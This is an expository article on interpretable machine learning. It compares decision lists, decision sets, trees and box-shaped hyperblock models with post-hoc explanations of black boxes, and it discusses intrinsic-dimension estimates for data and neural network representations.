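# Rule-based and box-shaped models as an alternative to explaining black-box machine learning

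## Rules, black boxes and two ways to get an explanation

Rule-based models make predictions using if-then statements about named quantities, such as a person's age, income or blood pressure. A computer learns the statements from past cases, and a person can read them. Much of modern machine learning instead uses models such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which often predict well but which nobody can follow by reading them. Some researchers add a second method to explain the unreadable model's output. Others would rather replace the unreadable model with rules or something equally plain. Researchers disagree about how often rules can replace such models and what the drawbacks are.

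### One loan application

Suppose a bank wants to predict whether a new applicant will repay a loan. It has records of several thousand earlier loans, including how each one ended. It describes every applicant by four numbers: yearly income, debt as a percentage of that income, years in the current job, and payments missed in the last two years. The new applicant earns 42,000 a year, has debts of 30% of income, has spent three years in the same job and has missed one payment. Each of these inputs is a feature. A classifier is a procedure that uses the features of a case to assign it to one of a fixed number of classes, here "repay" and "default". In training, an algorithm searches for a classifier that fits the earlier loans.

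A rule is an if-then statement whose condition joins a few tests on features with "and":

- IF income is at least 30,000 AND debt is at most 35%, THEN predict repayment.

The applicant passes both tests, so the rule predicts repayment. The rule restricts two features and leaves the other two free. Somebody with nine missed payments would also pass, which is one reason a usable classifier normally needs several rules and some way of combining them.

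One way is to put them in order. In a decision list, the reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that applies:

1. IF missed payments are 3 or more, THEN predict default.
2. ELSE IF income is at least 30,000 AND debt is at most 35%, THEN predict repayment.
3. ELSE IF years in the job are 5 or more AND missed payments are 0, THEN predict repayment.
4. ELSE predict default.

The applicant has one missed payment, so they get past line 1 and meet the condition in line 2, which predicts "repay". The order of the lines matters because a person with an income of 60,000, low debt and four missed payments also meets the condition in line 2, but line 1 applies to them first. To understand a prediction made at line 20, a reader has to know that none of the nineteen conditions above it were met.

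A decision set has no order, and each rule has to make sense alone:

- IF missed payments are 3 or more, THEN predict default.
- IF missed payments are at most 2 AND income is at least 30,000 AND debt is at most 35%, THEN predict repayment.
- IF missed payments are 0 AND years in the job are 5 or more, THEN predict repayment.
- IF income is below 30,000 AND debt is above 35%, THEN predict default.

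Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, who proposed decision sets in 2016, thought them easier to interpret than lists because a reader can consider each rule on its own. But the rules can conflict. Someone with an income of 25,000, debts of 50%, eight years in the job and a clean record satisfies both the rule about job tenure, which predicts repayment, and the rule about low income, which predicts default. Someone with the same income, debts of 20%, two years in the job and a clean record satisfies no rule. So a decision set needs a fallback class and a way to break ties, and the choice of tie-break can change the answer. Fürnkranz (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning*, gives a small example in which one rule with a weight of 0.9 favours one class while two rules with weights of 0.7 and 0.8 favour another. The first class wins if the heaviest rule decides, but the second wins if the weights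 for each class are added.

A decision tree avoids both troubles by asking its questions in a branching series:

- Are missed payments 3 or more? If yes, predict default.
- If no, is income at least 30,000?
  - If yes, is debt at most 35%? Predict repayment if it is, default if it is not.
  - If no, are years in the job 5 or more? Predict repayment if they are, default if they are not.

Every applicant ends at exactly one of five endpoints. Each path from the top to an endpoint is a rule, and this applicant's path (at most two missed payments, income of at least 30,000, debt of at most 35%) exactly matches the second rule of the decision set. The three models agree about this applicant, but not about everyone. For a person with an income of 50,000, debts of 40%, six years in the job and no missed payments, the list and the set predict "repay", while the tree predicts "default".

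### The same applicant in a forest and a neural network

A random forest is a large number of decision trees whose predictions count as votes. The training algorithm grows each tree on a different random sample of the bank's old loans, so the trees differ. If 340 out of 500 trees predict that the applicant will repay, the forest predicts repayment. Anyone can follow the applicant's path through one tree, but the forest's prediction depends on all 500 paths, which is more than anyone can hold in mind at once.

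A neural network uses arithmetic rather than yes-or-no questions about the features. It multiplies the four numbers by weights, adds up the results, passes each sum through a simple curve, and hands the output to another layer that does the same. The last layer produces a single number, perhaps 0.81, which the bank reads as the probability of repayment. Even a very small network, with two inner layers of 50 units each, has 2,851 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for anything a loan officer would recognise. The bank could print them all, and in a narrow sense the printout would be a complete account of how the network reached 0.81. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, consider this case and conclude that for all but trivial problems such a printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful.

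### Two senses of "black box"

People call forests and neural networks black boxes, a term that covers two conditions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes models that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from proprietary models, which their owners keep secret. The bank's four-line decision list would be a black box to the applicant if the bank refused to show it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. She writes that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it.

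If a simple model is hard to understand only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosing it is enough. Disclosure does very little for a neural network like the bank's, because its 2,851 numbers are as hard to interpret on paper as they are in the computer. A company's model can also be both complicated and secret.

### Building a readable model, or explaining an unreadable one

An inherently interpretable model is restricted to a form people can read directly, such as a short decision list, so the model is its own explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make the same distinction between "intrinsic" methods, which build structural constraints into a model, and "post-hoc"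 methods, which analyse an existing model.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A global explanation covers the whole model. The bank could get one by training a small decision tree, called a surrogate model, to imitate the forest's predictions over all applicants. A local explanation covers a single prediction, and might show that low debt counted most in this applicant's favour. A counterfactual explanation gives a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the result, such as debts of 34% instead of 40%.

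All of these raise the question of fidelity, or how closely the explanation agrees with what the model does. If the surrogate tree matches the forest for 90% of applicants, it is wrong for the other 10%, as Rudin points out, and a person who sees only the surrogate cannot tell which applicants those are. A surrogate could also match the forest's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. If people with long job tenure also tend to have high incomes in the bank's records, a surrogate could reproduce most of the forest's predictions from tenure, even if the forest relied on income.

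Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) observe in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* that a rule set is a global model, while the single rule that applies to a case works as a local explanation for that case. This explanation is completely faithful to the model because the applicant reads the same rule that the model used to make the decision.

The look of an explanation is not a reliable guide to how it was produced. Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* that researchers have been extracting rules and trees from neural networks since the mid-1990s. A tree on a loan officer's screen might therefore be the classifier itself or only an approximation of one, and Sheh and Monteath warn that the end user may be unable to tell which.

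### What "interpretable" means

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Rudin thinks an all-purpose one is impossible because what makes a model interpretable varies from field to field. She says only that an interpretable model usually obeys some constraint on its form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the subject. Gambhir and colleagues use the common definitions but say it is still an open question whether they are good ones.

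Part of the difficulty is that the word has several meanings. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish whether a person can read and apply a model, whether it fits what that person already knows, and whether it serves the purpose at hand. Their example is a model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can apply even though nobody should believe it. They have a test for the narrowest of these ideas, which they call comprehensibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases.

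Such tests require human participants, and most researchers who study learning algorithms count the model's parts instead. According to Atzmueller and colleagues, size is one of the most common measures, since a computer can calculate it directly and even optimise for it during training. The usual justification is that people can keep only a limited number of items in mind at once, which Rudin puts at seven plus or minus two, citing the standard figure.

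A model's size depends on what is counted. The bank's decision list has three rules and a fallback, with five conditions among them. The decision set has four rules and eight conditions. The tree is the smallest of the three by conditions, because it contains only four questions, but the largest by rules, because each of its five endpoints amounts to a rule. A small model can also be unclear, for example when its feature names mean nothing to the reader. Fürnkranz and colleagues doubt that people generally find shorter rules more convincing.

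### From covering problems to a call to stop explaining

Rule learning is older than most of the methods it now competes with. In 1969 Ryszard Michalski presented a paper on "quasi-minimal" solutions to the covering problem at a symposium in Bled, Yugoslavia. A quasi-minimal solution is a nearly smallest collection of descriptions that together cover all the examples of a class, so the preference for small models was there from the start. Ronald Rivest's paper *Learning decision lists* followed in 1987.

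In 1983 Michalski explicitly called for learned descriptions to resemble the way people represent knowledge, a comprehensibility postulate he thought crucial. Fürnkranz and colleagues complain that later work rarely followed it except by equating comprehensible with simple. Donald Michie, another pioneer of the period, wanted researchers to judge machine learning on both predictive accuracy and the comprehensibility of what the machine had learned. According to Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, the textbook definitions of the 1990s kept only accuracy because it was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. This favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones.

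The statistician Leo Breiman, who devised the random forest, wrote the best-known defence of the turn towards accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) described two cultures. One assumes that a particular random process generated the data and works out its details, while the other treats the process as unknown and looks for an algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought that statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first had led to irrelevant theory and questionable conclusions. His distinction does not exactly match the one between readable and unreadable models, since a decision tree is readable but also makes no assumption about how the data arose. Still, his argument gave people a reason to accept a model they could not read if its predictions were accurate.

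In 2013, Freitas wrote in *Comprehensible classification models* that the vast majority of the literature evaluated classifiers by predictive accuracy alone. The success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then made interpretability a problem again, and much of the new work was on post-hoc explanation. Rudin protested against that work in a 2019 journal paper, urging people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead.

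### The dispute

Rudin and those who agree with her hold that for tables of meaningful features, like the bank's loan records, a readable model can usually predict about as well as an unreadable one, provided that skilled people prepare the data and build the model. If so, using a black box with an added explanation risks false explanations for no benefit. Atzmueller and colleagues agree that a readable model is preferable wherever it can be highly accurate, but they point to large benchmarks in which forests and similar models beat single trees and rule lists on average, and they note that images and text often call for models with a great many parameters. Lower accuracy can also harm people, since the bank's simpler model may turn away applicants who would have repaid. Some uses also don't require the true reason. Sheh and Monteath would let a service robot give a merely plausible account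 of its behaviour to a puzzled user, though not to someone investigating a failure. Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts, mainly how much accuracy a readable model gives up on a particular task and how reliable an after-the-fact explanation is. The rest is about values, such as how much accuracy, if any, the bank ought to give up so that the applicant can see the actual rule.

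## Box-shaped patterns and why they are easy to read

The bank's rule from the loan example is "income is at least 30,000 and debt is at most 35%". On a chart with income along the bottom and debt up the side, the applicants who satisfy it fall inside a rectangle with its left edge at 30,000 and its top edge at 35%. A third condition, on years in the job, would turn the rectangle into a box. Nobody can draw the equivalent for nine or 784 features, but it is defined in the same way. People who favour these models think they also stay easy to read with that many features, at least while there are few conditions.

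### What counts as a box

Write a case with n features as a list of numbers x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ), and let S be the set of features that the rule restricts. The box is the set of all points x for which

mᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every feature i in S,

where mᵢ is the lower bound on feature i and Mᵢ is the upper bound. Features outside S can take any value, and the number of features in S is the rule length. In the bank's rule, S contains income and debt, so the rule length is 2. Only one bound on each feature does any work, since the upper bound on income and the lower bound on debt sit at the ends of their scales.

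*Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks* (Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk, 2025) defines a box by bounds on all n features. This is equivalent to bounding only some of them, because an interval that spans a feature's whole range excludes no points. The box assigns its dominant class to any point inside it and makes no prediction for points outside.

People often call these regions hypercubes. Sabbatini (2023), for example, uses "hypercubic" for the regions that some methods fit to a black box's predictions. Strictly speaking, though, a hypercube has sides of equal length. Kovalerchuk and Hayes (2021), in *Discovering Interpretable Machine Learning Models in Parallel Coordinates*, define it by a centre c and one side length L, so that |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ L/2 for every feature. Their "hyper-block", or hyperrectangle, has a separate length Lᵢ for each feature, and a hypercube is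 the special case where all the lengths are equal. Equal sides make little sense in the bank example, because income and job tenure have no common unit. The sides could be equal only after rescaling the features, and a different rescaling would produce a different cube.

Every path through a decision tree is also a box. Kovalerchuk and Hayes give the example of the path x₁ > 5, x₂ < 6, x₃ > 2 on features that run from 0 to 10, which is the box with x₁ between 5 and 10, x₂ between 0 and 6, and x₃ between 2 and 10. Turning boxes into a tree is harder. A tree has to start with one question that sorts every case, so its boxes never overlap and together fill the whole space. Boxes that don't come from a tree can overlap, leave gaps and have no feature in common, so a tree may have to cut some of them into pieces to reproduce them.

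### The argument for readability

The claim that a box explains itself rests on several properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

A box's bounds are in the features' own units, so a loan officer can compare a bound on income with what people earn. Snyder and colleagues contrast this with an invented formula for heart disease, which divides half a patient's weight by a weighted sum of age and smoking status and then subtracts 9.04 times cholesterol. Even if the formula predicted well, a cardiologist could not compare it with anything known about hearts. They object to nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a case the class of the most similar past cases, for a similar reason. Measuring similarity by distance combines differences in age, weight and cholesterol into one number, so a large difference in an unimportant feature can outweigh a small difference in an important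 one.

A box is easy to read only if the reader understands its features. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a warning system for intensive care whose rules have conditions such as a blood pressure trend with a z-value below −1.0 and a heart rate trend with a z-value above 0.6. These conditions form a box, but to understand it, a nurse has to know that a z-value is the number of standard deviations from an average.

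A reader can check a box's conditions one at a time. They can see whether an applicant's debt is at most 35% without considering income, and a high income cannot make up for too much debt. In a weighted sum, any feature can compensate for any other, so the reader has to finish the calculation before learning the answer. Sheh and Monteath point out that many explanations, such as rankings of the most important features, show which features a model used but not how it used them. A rule gives the range of values required for each feature it uses.

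A case is either inside a box or outside it, and one violated bound is enough to show why it is outside. For example, an applicant with debts of 40% is outside the bank's box whatever their income. Another "repay" box might still contain that applicant, so to explain a rejection the bank has to name a violated bound for every "repay" box. This is easy with three boxes but becomes tedious as the number grows.

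How the boxes combine also affects how easy a prediction is to explain. In Wang and colleagues' system, an alert goes off when all the conditions of any one rule hold, so that rule fully explains the alert. Snyder and colleagues let overlapping boxes vote, with each vote weighted by 1/N, where N is the number of boxes in that box's class. If boxes of two classes contain the same case, an explanation has to list all of those boxes and give the total number of boxes in each class.

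Finally, an expert can object to one part of the model without understanding the rest. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tested a version of this with a model that predicts whether a child in intensive care can safely come off a ventilator. An algorithm selected 46 rules from hospital records. For each rule, 25 doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged whether patients who met it had a better or worse chance of safely coming off the ventilator than patients in general. The median respondent needed about 20 minutes, or 26 seconds per rule.

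The clinicians mostly agreed with the data. They disagreed most about children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. None of the children in this group in the training data had successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later, so the model ranked the group last of the 46. The clinicians ranked it near the top. In new data, the group's success rate was 20% at the same unit and 40% at a second hospital, so the clinicians were right to distrust the 0% rate in the training data.

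When Digitale and colleagues reduced the influence of disputed rules, the model's AUC at the second hospital rose slightly, from 0.791 to 0.799. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. At the original unit, it fell from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference small enough to be chance. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes the same pattern in earlier work, where human review of learned rules helped on an outside sample but not on the original test set.

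This is decent evidence that experts can spot a bad rule, but only indirect evidence that they can correct a single bound, because the clinicians saw summaries of the patients who met each rule and judged each group as a whole. The model also adds up weighted rules, so no single rule accounts for a prediction.

### Merging boxes and dropping what does no work

Snyder and colleagues wanted to find out how few boxes they could use without losing accuracy. Their program starts with many small boxes, each containing training cases of only one class, and some containing just one case. It picks a box and tries to merge it with another of the same class. For each feature, it takes the lower of the two lower bounds and the higher of the two upper bounds, which gives the smallest box that contains both. The program keeps the merged box only if it contains no training case of another class.

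Suppose the bank has two boxes of repaid loans. One covers incomes of 30,000 to 45,000 and debts of 10% to 20%, and the other covers incomes of 50,000 to 70,000 and debts of 15% to 30%. The merged box would run from 30,000 to 70,000 and from 10% to 30%. If a past borrower with an income of 47,000 and debts of 25% defaulted, the merger fails because the merged box would include that borrower, who was in neither original box.

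Once no more mergers are possible, the program looks for conditions it can drop. It widens one feature's interval to the full range and checks whether the box then includes any case of another class. If it doesn't, the program removes the condition. In the iris data, which has four measurements for each flower, one condition is enough to pick out all 50 flowers of the species *Iris setosa*.

The order in which conditions are dropped matters, because dropping a condition on tenure may make the condition on debt necessary. The program uses the coefficients of a separate linear model to set the order, which doesn't guarantee the shortest possible rule. Snyder and colleagues note that a domain expert may choose a better order.

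The program also removes whole boxes. It assigns each training case to the largest box that contains it, then deletes any box left with fewer cases than a set threshold. Snyder and colleagues also describe joining two boxes with an "or" when they differ on only one feature. With nine features, this replaces eighteen conditions with ten.

### From nine features to 784

They tried the method on three tasks. One uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992), a collection of 699 cases with nine cell features, such as clump thickness, each scored from 1 to 10. Excluding cases with missing values leaves 683, of which 444 are benign and 239 malignant. The other two use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel is a feature.

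| Task | Features | Boxes | Conditions | Average rule length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant | 9 | 9.8 | 28.4 | about 3 | 96.6% |
| Digit 2 or 7 | 784 | 44 | 749 | about 17 | 98.87% |
| All ten digits | 784 | 2,534 | 1.43 million | about 564 | 94.4% |

The figures for the two smaller tasks are averages over ten rounds. In each round, the program trained on nine tenths of the data and classified the remaining tenth.

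The breast cancer model is short enough to read in full. Its largest benign box contains 93.2% of the benign cases and has four conditions, on the uniformity of cell shape, bare nuclei, bland chromatin and mitoses. A single condition on bland chromatin picks out 31% of the malignant cases. On the same data, a random forest was 96.9% accurate and a single decision tree 93.5%. The boxes and the forest differ by about two patients out of 683, and the boxes' accuracy varied from 92.5% to 100% between rounds, so the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

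Shortening the model may have slightly reduced its accuracy. The earlier version of the method, from Huber (2024), *Human-Centered Machine Learning with Interpretable Visual Knowledge Discovery*, reached 97.74% accuracy with about 38 boxes and 339 conditions. Snyder and colleagues removed more than 90% of the conditions and lost 1.12 percentage points. They say this amounts to at most two or three extra mistakes, but 1.12% of 683 cases is between seven and eight.

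The breast cancer data are also unusually easy to classify. Kovalerchuk and Hayes found that a rule calling a case benign if its bare nuclei score is below 3, and malignant otherwise, is right for 623 of the 683 cases, or 91.2%. Requiring a normal nucleoli score below 4 as well raises this to 93.9%, and a third condition, on the size of single epithelial cells, raises it to 94.6%. They chose these rules using all the data, so the figures are slightly optimistic. Still, when one feature classifies so many cases correctly, a good result for short rules is weak evidence of how they would do on harder problems.

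The task of telling a 2 from a 7 is better evidence that rules can stay short when there are many features. The average box restricts only 17 of the 784 pixels. Simplification raised accuracy slightly, from 98.28% to 98.87%, though Huber's larger model had reached 99.44%. The rules may stay short because the images have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in far fewer than 784 ways. But rule length doesn't measure intrinsic dimension, since a box only needs enough conditions to keep the other class out.

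These rules are harder to read than their length suggests. A pathologist knows what a bare nucleus is, but the brightness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself. A reader can easily check whether an image meets seventeen such conditions but would struggle to understand them, and nobody could tell whether a particular bound is sensible.

The rules become very long when they cover all ten digits. Before simplification, the 9,984 boxes had 7.83 million conditions, or 784 each, so every box restricted every pixel. Snyder and colleagues could delete redundant boxes, but testing every condition would have taken too much computation, so they tried to drop conditions only near the edges of the images. The average of 564 conditions per box therefore partly reflects this limited trimming. Full trimming might give much shorter rules, although a box for the digit 4 has to exclude nine other digits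 instead of one.

Snyder and colleagues argue that even the ten-digit model is more transparent than a neural network with 25 million or more parameters, because people can trace each decision. They suggest tracing decisions with parallel coordinates, a chart that gives each feature its own vertical axis, so that a case becomes a zigzag line and a box becomes a band around it. This works well for nine features, but for the ten-digit model, a person would have to compare an image with 564 brightness ranges to confirm that it belongs in one box. Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Re-interpreting rules interpretability* that supposedly interpretable models are often too large and complex to understand in practice. The ten-digit model is also much less accurate than the best alternative. It gets about 556 of the 10,000 test images wrong, compared with the equivalent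 of 23 for a neural network that Snyder and colleagues cite.

### Diagonals, edges and gaps

Some simple patterns are not shaped like boxes. Sheh and Monteath give the example of two classes separated by the line y = x. "y is greater than x" is easy to understand, but a decision tree needs many rules to express it. They consider those rules no more informative to a person than the weights of a neural network. They warn that being able to trace a model's path to a decision does not make the model usefully explainable.

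A diagonal boundary between classes takes many boxes to approximate closely. Suppose two features each run from 0 to 1, and one class fills the triangle below the diagonal. The largest box that fits inside the triangle covers half of it. The best arrangement of k boxes is a staircase with k equal steps, which covers k/(k + 1) of the triangle. Covering 90% therefore takes 9 boxes, and covering 99% takes 99.

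Boxes can only approximate a sloping boundary, but a better choice of features can remove the slope. If the bank recorded debt and income as two amounts of money, the limit "debt is at most 35% of income" would be a sloping line. The bank instead records debt as a percentage of income, so the same limit is a single bound, though somebody has to know in advance which ratio matters.

A box has abrupt edges, so the bank's box includes an applicant with debts of 35% but excludes a practically identical one with debts of 35.1%. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a guide for medical statisticians, advises against cut-points partly because people just below one are rarely, if ever, completely different from people just above it. It cites a study of weight gain in pregnancy in which splitting body mass index into two groups lost as much information as throwing away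 about a third of the data.

Real data sometimes contain sharp edges, but these may come from how people make decisions. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that when doctors act on round-number thresholds, patients' risk of death can jump at those numbers. If doctors treat everyone above a threshold, a patient just above it may do better than a slightly healthier one just below it. A box could fit that jump very well, and a reader could easily mistake the jump for a fact about the disease.

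In Snyder and colleagues' models, merging sets each bound at the lowest or highest value among the merged training cases, so the exact number depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. An expert who disputes a bound may be objecting to a value that came from one unusual patient.

Boxes also leave gaps, as the bank's decision set did. A model can leave the cases in these gaps unclassified instead of assigning them a fallback class. In *Parallel Coordinates for Discovery of Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Hayes and Kovalerchuk (2023) tried this on the breast cancer data. Their 22 boxes classified 99.7% of the cases correctly, but several boxes held only a handful of cases and probably fitted chance patterns in the sample. Removing the boxes with nine or fewer cases left 29 cases unclassified, and accuracy on the rest was 99.85%. A stricter cut left 91 cases unclassified and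 did not improve accuracy further. They built and tested the boxes on the same cases, so accuracy would probably be lower on new patients.

Snyder and colleagues add a fallback to classify the cases that no box covers, and the accuracies in the table include it. On the ten-digit task, the boxes covered only 70% of the test images and classified 94.8% of them correctly. The fallback classified the other 30%, which have no rule to read, and got 93.7% right. It is a nearest-neighbour method, a type of model that Snyder and colleagues criticise as hard to interpret. Their version counts how many features of a past case are close to those of the new one, then lets the most similar cases vote. With nine features, a doctor could look at the matching cases and see where they agree, but with 784 pixels the count is just another single number.

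## What having few dimensions means for rules, forests and neural networks

The rules for telling a 2 from a 7 restricted about 17 of 784 pixels on average. Saying that such rules are readable because the pattern they describe has few dimensions conflates three different quantities.

The first is rule length, the number of features a rule restricts. The second is the intrinsic dimension of the data, the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe where the data points lie. The third is the intrinsic dimension of a neural network's internal representations. When a network processes an image, the outputs of a layer with 4,096 units form one point in a space with 4,096 axes. Many images give a cloud of points, and researchers estimate how many coordinates are needed to describe it.

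A box has as many dimensions as there are features, even when its rule is short. The bank's rule "income is at least 30,000 and debt is at most 35%" has length 2, but applicants who satisfy it can still differ in all four features, so the box is four-dimensional. A bound narrows a feature's range but does not remove a dimension. Only an exact equation, such as "debt equals 35% of income", would do that.

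A rule can also need fewer or more conditions than the data have dimensions. If 100 features vary independently and one of them determines the class, the data have 100 dimensions but the rule needs only one condition. Points on a circle have one dimension, since the angle alone locates them, but a box that picks out the upper right quarter of the circle needs a lower bound on both the horizontal and the vertical position. Either bound alone would let in another quarter.

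### Estimating dimension by counting neighbours

One way to estimate intrinsic dimension is to count how many points lie within some distance of a given point, then increase the distance and see how fast the count grows. Take points spaced one unit apart along a line, on a square grid or on a cubic grid:

| Arrangement | Neighbours within 5 units | Neighbours within 10 units | Growth | Estimated dimension |
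|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10 | 20 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Square grid | 80 | 316 | 3.95 | 1.98 |
| Cubic grid | 514 | 4,168 | 8.11 | 3.02 |

In D dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies the count by about 2 to the power D, so the last column gives the base-2 logarithm of the growth factor. The line's value would still be 1 if it ran diagonally through a space of 784 features.

Agrawal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Simpler Hyperparameter Optimization for Software Analytics*, estimate dimension from the distances between all pairs of points. They calculate C(r), the share of pairs closer together than r, plot ln C(r) against ln r, and take the steepest slope as the dimension. On artificial tables of independent random columns, the method gave 6.0 for 5 columns, 10.3 for 10, 16.0 for 20 and 23.1 for 40. Its estimates are therefore roughly right up to ten dimensions but far too low at forty.

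Another estimator, TwoNN, uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) defines μ as the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are evenly spread at that small scale, the probability density of μ is d/μ^(d+1), where d is the dimension. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1 in 2 on a line and 1 in 1,024 in ten dimensions. The estimate of d is 1 divided by the average of ln μ, so an average of 0.1 gives a dimension of 10. TwoNN also underestimates the dimension once the true value passes about 20.

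Both methods depend on the units of the features. If the bank records income in single dollars and job tenure in years, the distance between two applicants is almost entirely their difference in income, and the estimated dimension will be close to 1. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can reduce the measured dimension to one. Boxes don't have this problem, because changing dollars to cents changes the number in the rule but not which applicants satisfy it.

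### When tables have few dimensions

Agrawal's group measured the dimensionality of more than 100 real tables. Those from software engineering averaged 3.1 dimensions, while 37 general ones from the UCI repository, including credit and medical data, averaged 6.8. Most of these tables had between 10 and 60 features.

Tables have few dimensions mainly when their columns repeat one another. If the bank stores income, total debt and debt as a percentage of income, the third column follows from the other two, so it adds a feature but no dimension. *Learning to Recognize Actionable Static Code Warnings (is Intrinsically Easy)* (2020) tries to predict which automatic warnings about possible faults in code programmers will act on. Its data are an extreme case, with up to 58 features but fewer than two underlying dimensions. The features include the lines of code added, changed and deleted in a file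 over three months, and the same counts over 25 revisions.

Columns that measure unrelated things each add a dimension, so a table with forty independent columns has forty dimensions even if the estimator reports fewer. A score of 23 for a wide table might therefore mean that its columns overlap, or only that the estimator has reached its limit.

Having few dimensions can make a problem easy for many kinds of model, which weakens the case for a black box, but it doesn't make box-shaped models the best choice. Rules did not stand out on the warnings data, where decision trees, random forests, deep neural networks and support vector machines usually found over 95% of the warnings that mattered, with false alarms usually under 5%. The recommended method was a linear support vector machine, which classifies cases by a weighted sum of features. On the 37 general tables, Agrawal and colleagues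 got the best results from a random forest 23 times and never from a single decision tree.

### Dimensions inside a neural network

Ansuini's team applied TwoNN to 14 networks that classify photographs. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers, peaking at 100 to 120 in most of the networks, then fell. In the last hidden layer it was between about 12 and 25, although these layers had 512 to 4,096 units. Networks with lower final estimates made fewer mistakes on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between the estimate and the error rate. In a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the final estimate stayed high.

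These few dimensions are not a short list of directions that somebody could label. In the last hidden layer of the network VGG-16, TwoNN gave about 18 dimensions. Principal component analysis, which finds straight directions along which the data vary, took about 200 directions to account for 90% of the variance. Ansuini and colleagues concluded that the points lie on a curved surface, so about 18 coordinates may describe any small part of it, even though the whole surface bends through many more directions.

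Language models give similar results. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) examined five models that represent a passage by 4,096 numbers at each layer. The estimated dimension was in the tens and peaked in the intermediate layers. The peak was absent in untrained models and much smaller when the words were shuffled, so Cheng and colleagues linked it to the processing of language. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found the same peak, and its estimates were always orders of magnitude below the number of units, which was more than 3,500.

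The rise in the estimates cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the layers of nearly all networks are Lipschitz functions, meaning that they stretch the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a function cannot spread a curve out into a surface, so the true dimension can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead closely follow how evenly the variation is spread over straight directions.

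They add that a language model's possible inputs form a countable set, which has dimension zero in the strict sense. The same reasoning applies to many tables. Each case in the breast cancer data consists of nine whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so the data's strict dimension is also zero. A dimension estimate for such data describes how the points spread out at a chosen scale, which can still be useful.

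The choice of scale can even reverse a comparison. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared the dimension of a model's representations of nouns and prepositions. Nouns appeared to have the higher dimension in a comparison that used 10,000 examples of each and neighbourhoods of up to 128 points, but prepositions had the higher dimension when the sample was limited to 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word. The first sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions, so each noun appeared about four times on average and each preposition more than 200 times. As a result, a preposition's neighbours were mostly the same word in other sentences, whereas a noun's were mostly other nouns.

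The low values in the final layers are more credible than the rise, because theory allows the dimension to fall, though the exact numbers may still be wrong. The low values are reasonable evidence that the thousands of outputs in a layer are highly redundant, but they haven't made the networks readable.

### What named features add

A better explanation for the readability of rules is that their coordinates are named features. The bank can test this with a thought experiment. Suppose it converts income and debt to comparable scales, then replaces them with two mixtures:

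u = 0.6 × income + 0.8 × debt

v = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt

This changes no distance between applicants, so every neighbour-based estimate of dimension stays the same. It is also easy to reverse, so no information is lost. The data have as many dimensions as before, and the rule is still a box of length 2. But a loan officer who reads "u is between 1.2 and 1.5 and v is at least 0.4" cannot tell whether the rule is sensible, because the meaning of the coordinates has changed.

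Named dimensions are not enough to make rules understandable either. Every pixel in a digit image has a name, its row and column, but the rules about pixels were still hard to understand.

Low-dimensional data also create a problem for this argument, because many different short rules pick out nearly the same cases. When 58 features vary along two dimensions, many of them carry almost the same information, so one rule may use a file's age and another its size. Either rule can describe its model exactly, but a reader could easily conclude that programmers care about a file's age when the algorithm might just as well have picked its size.

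### The regions of a ReLU network

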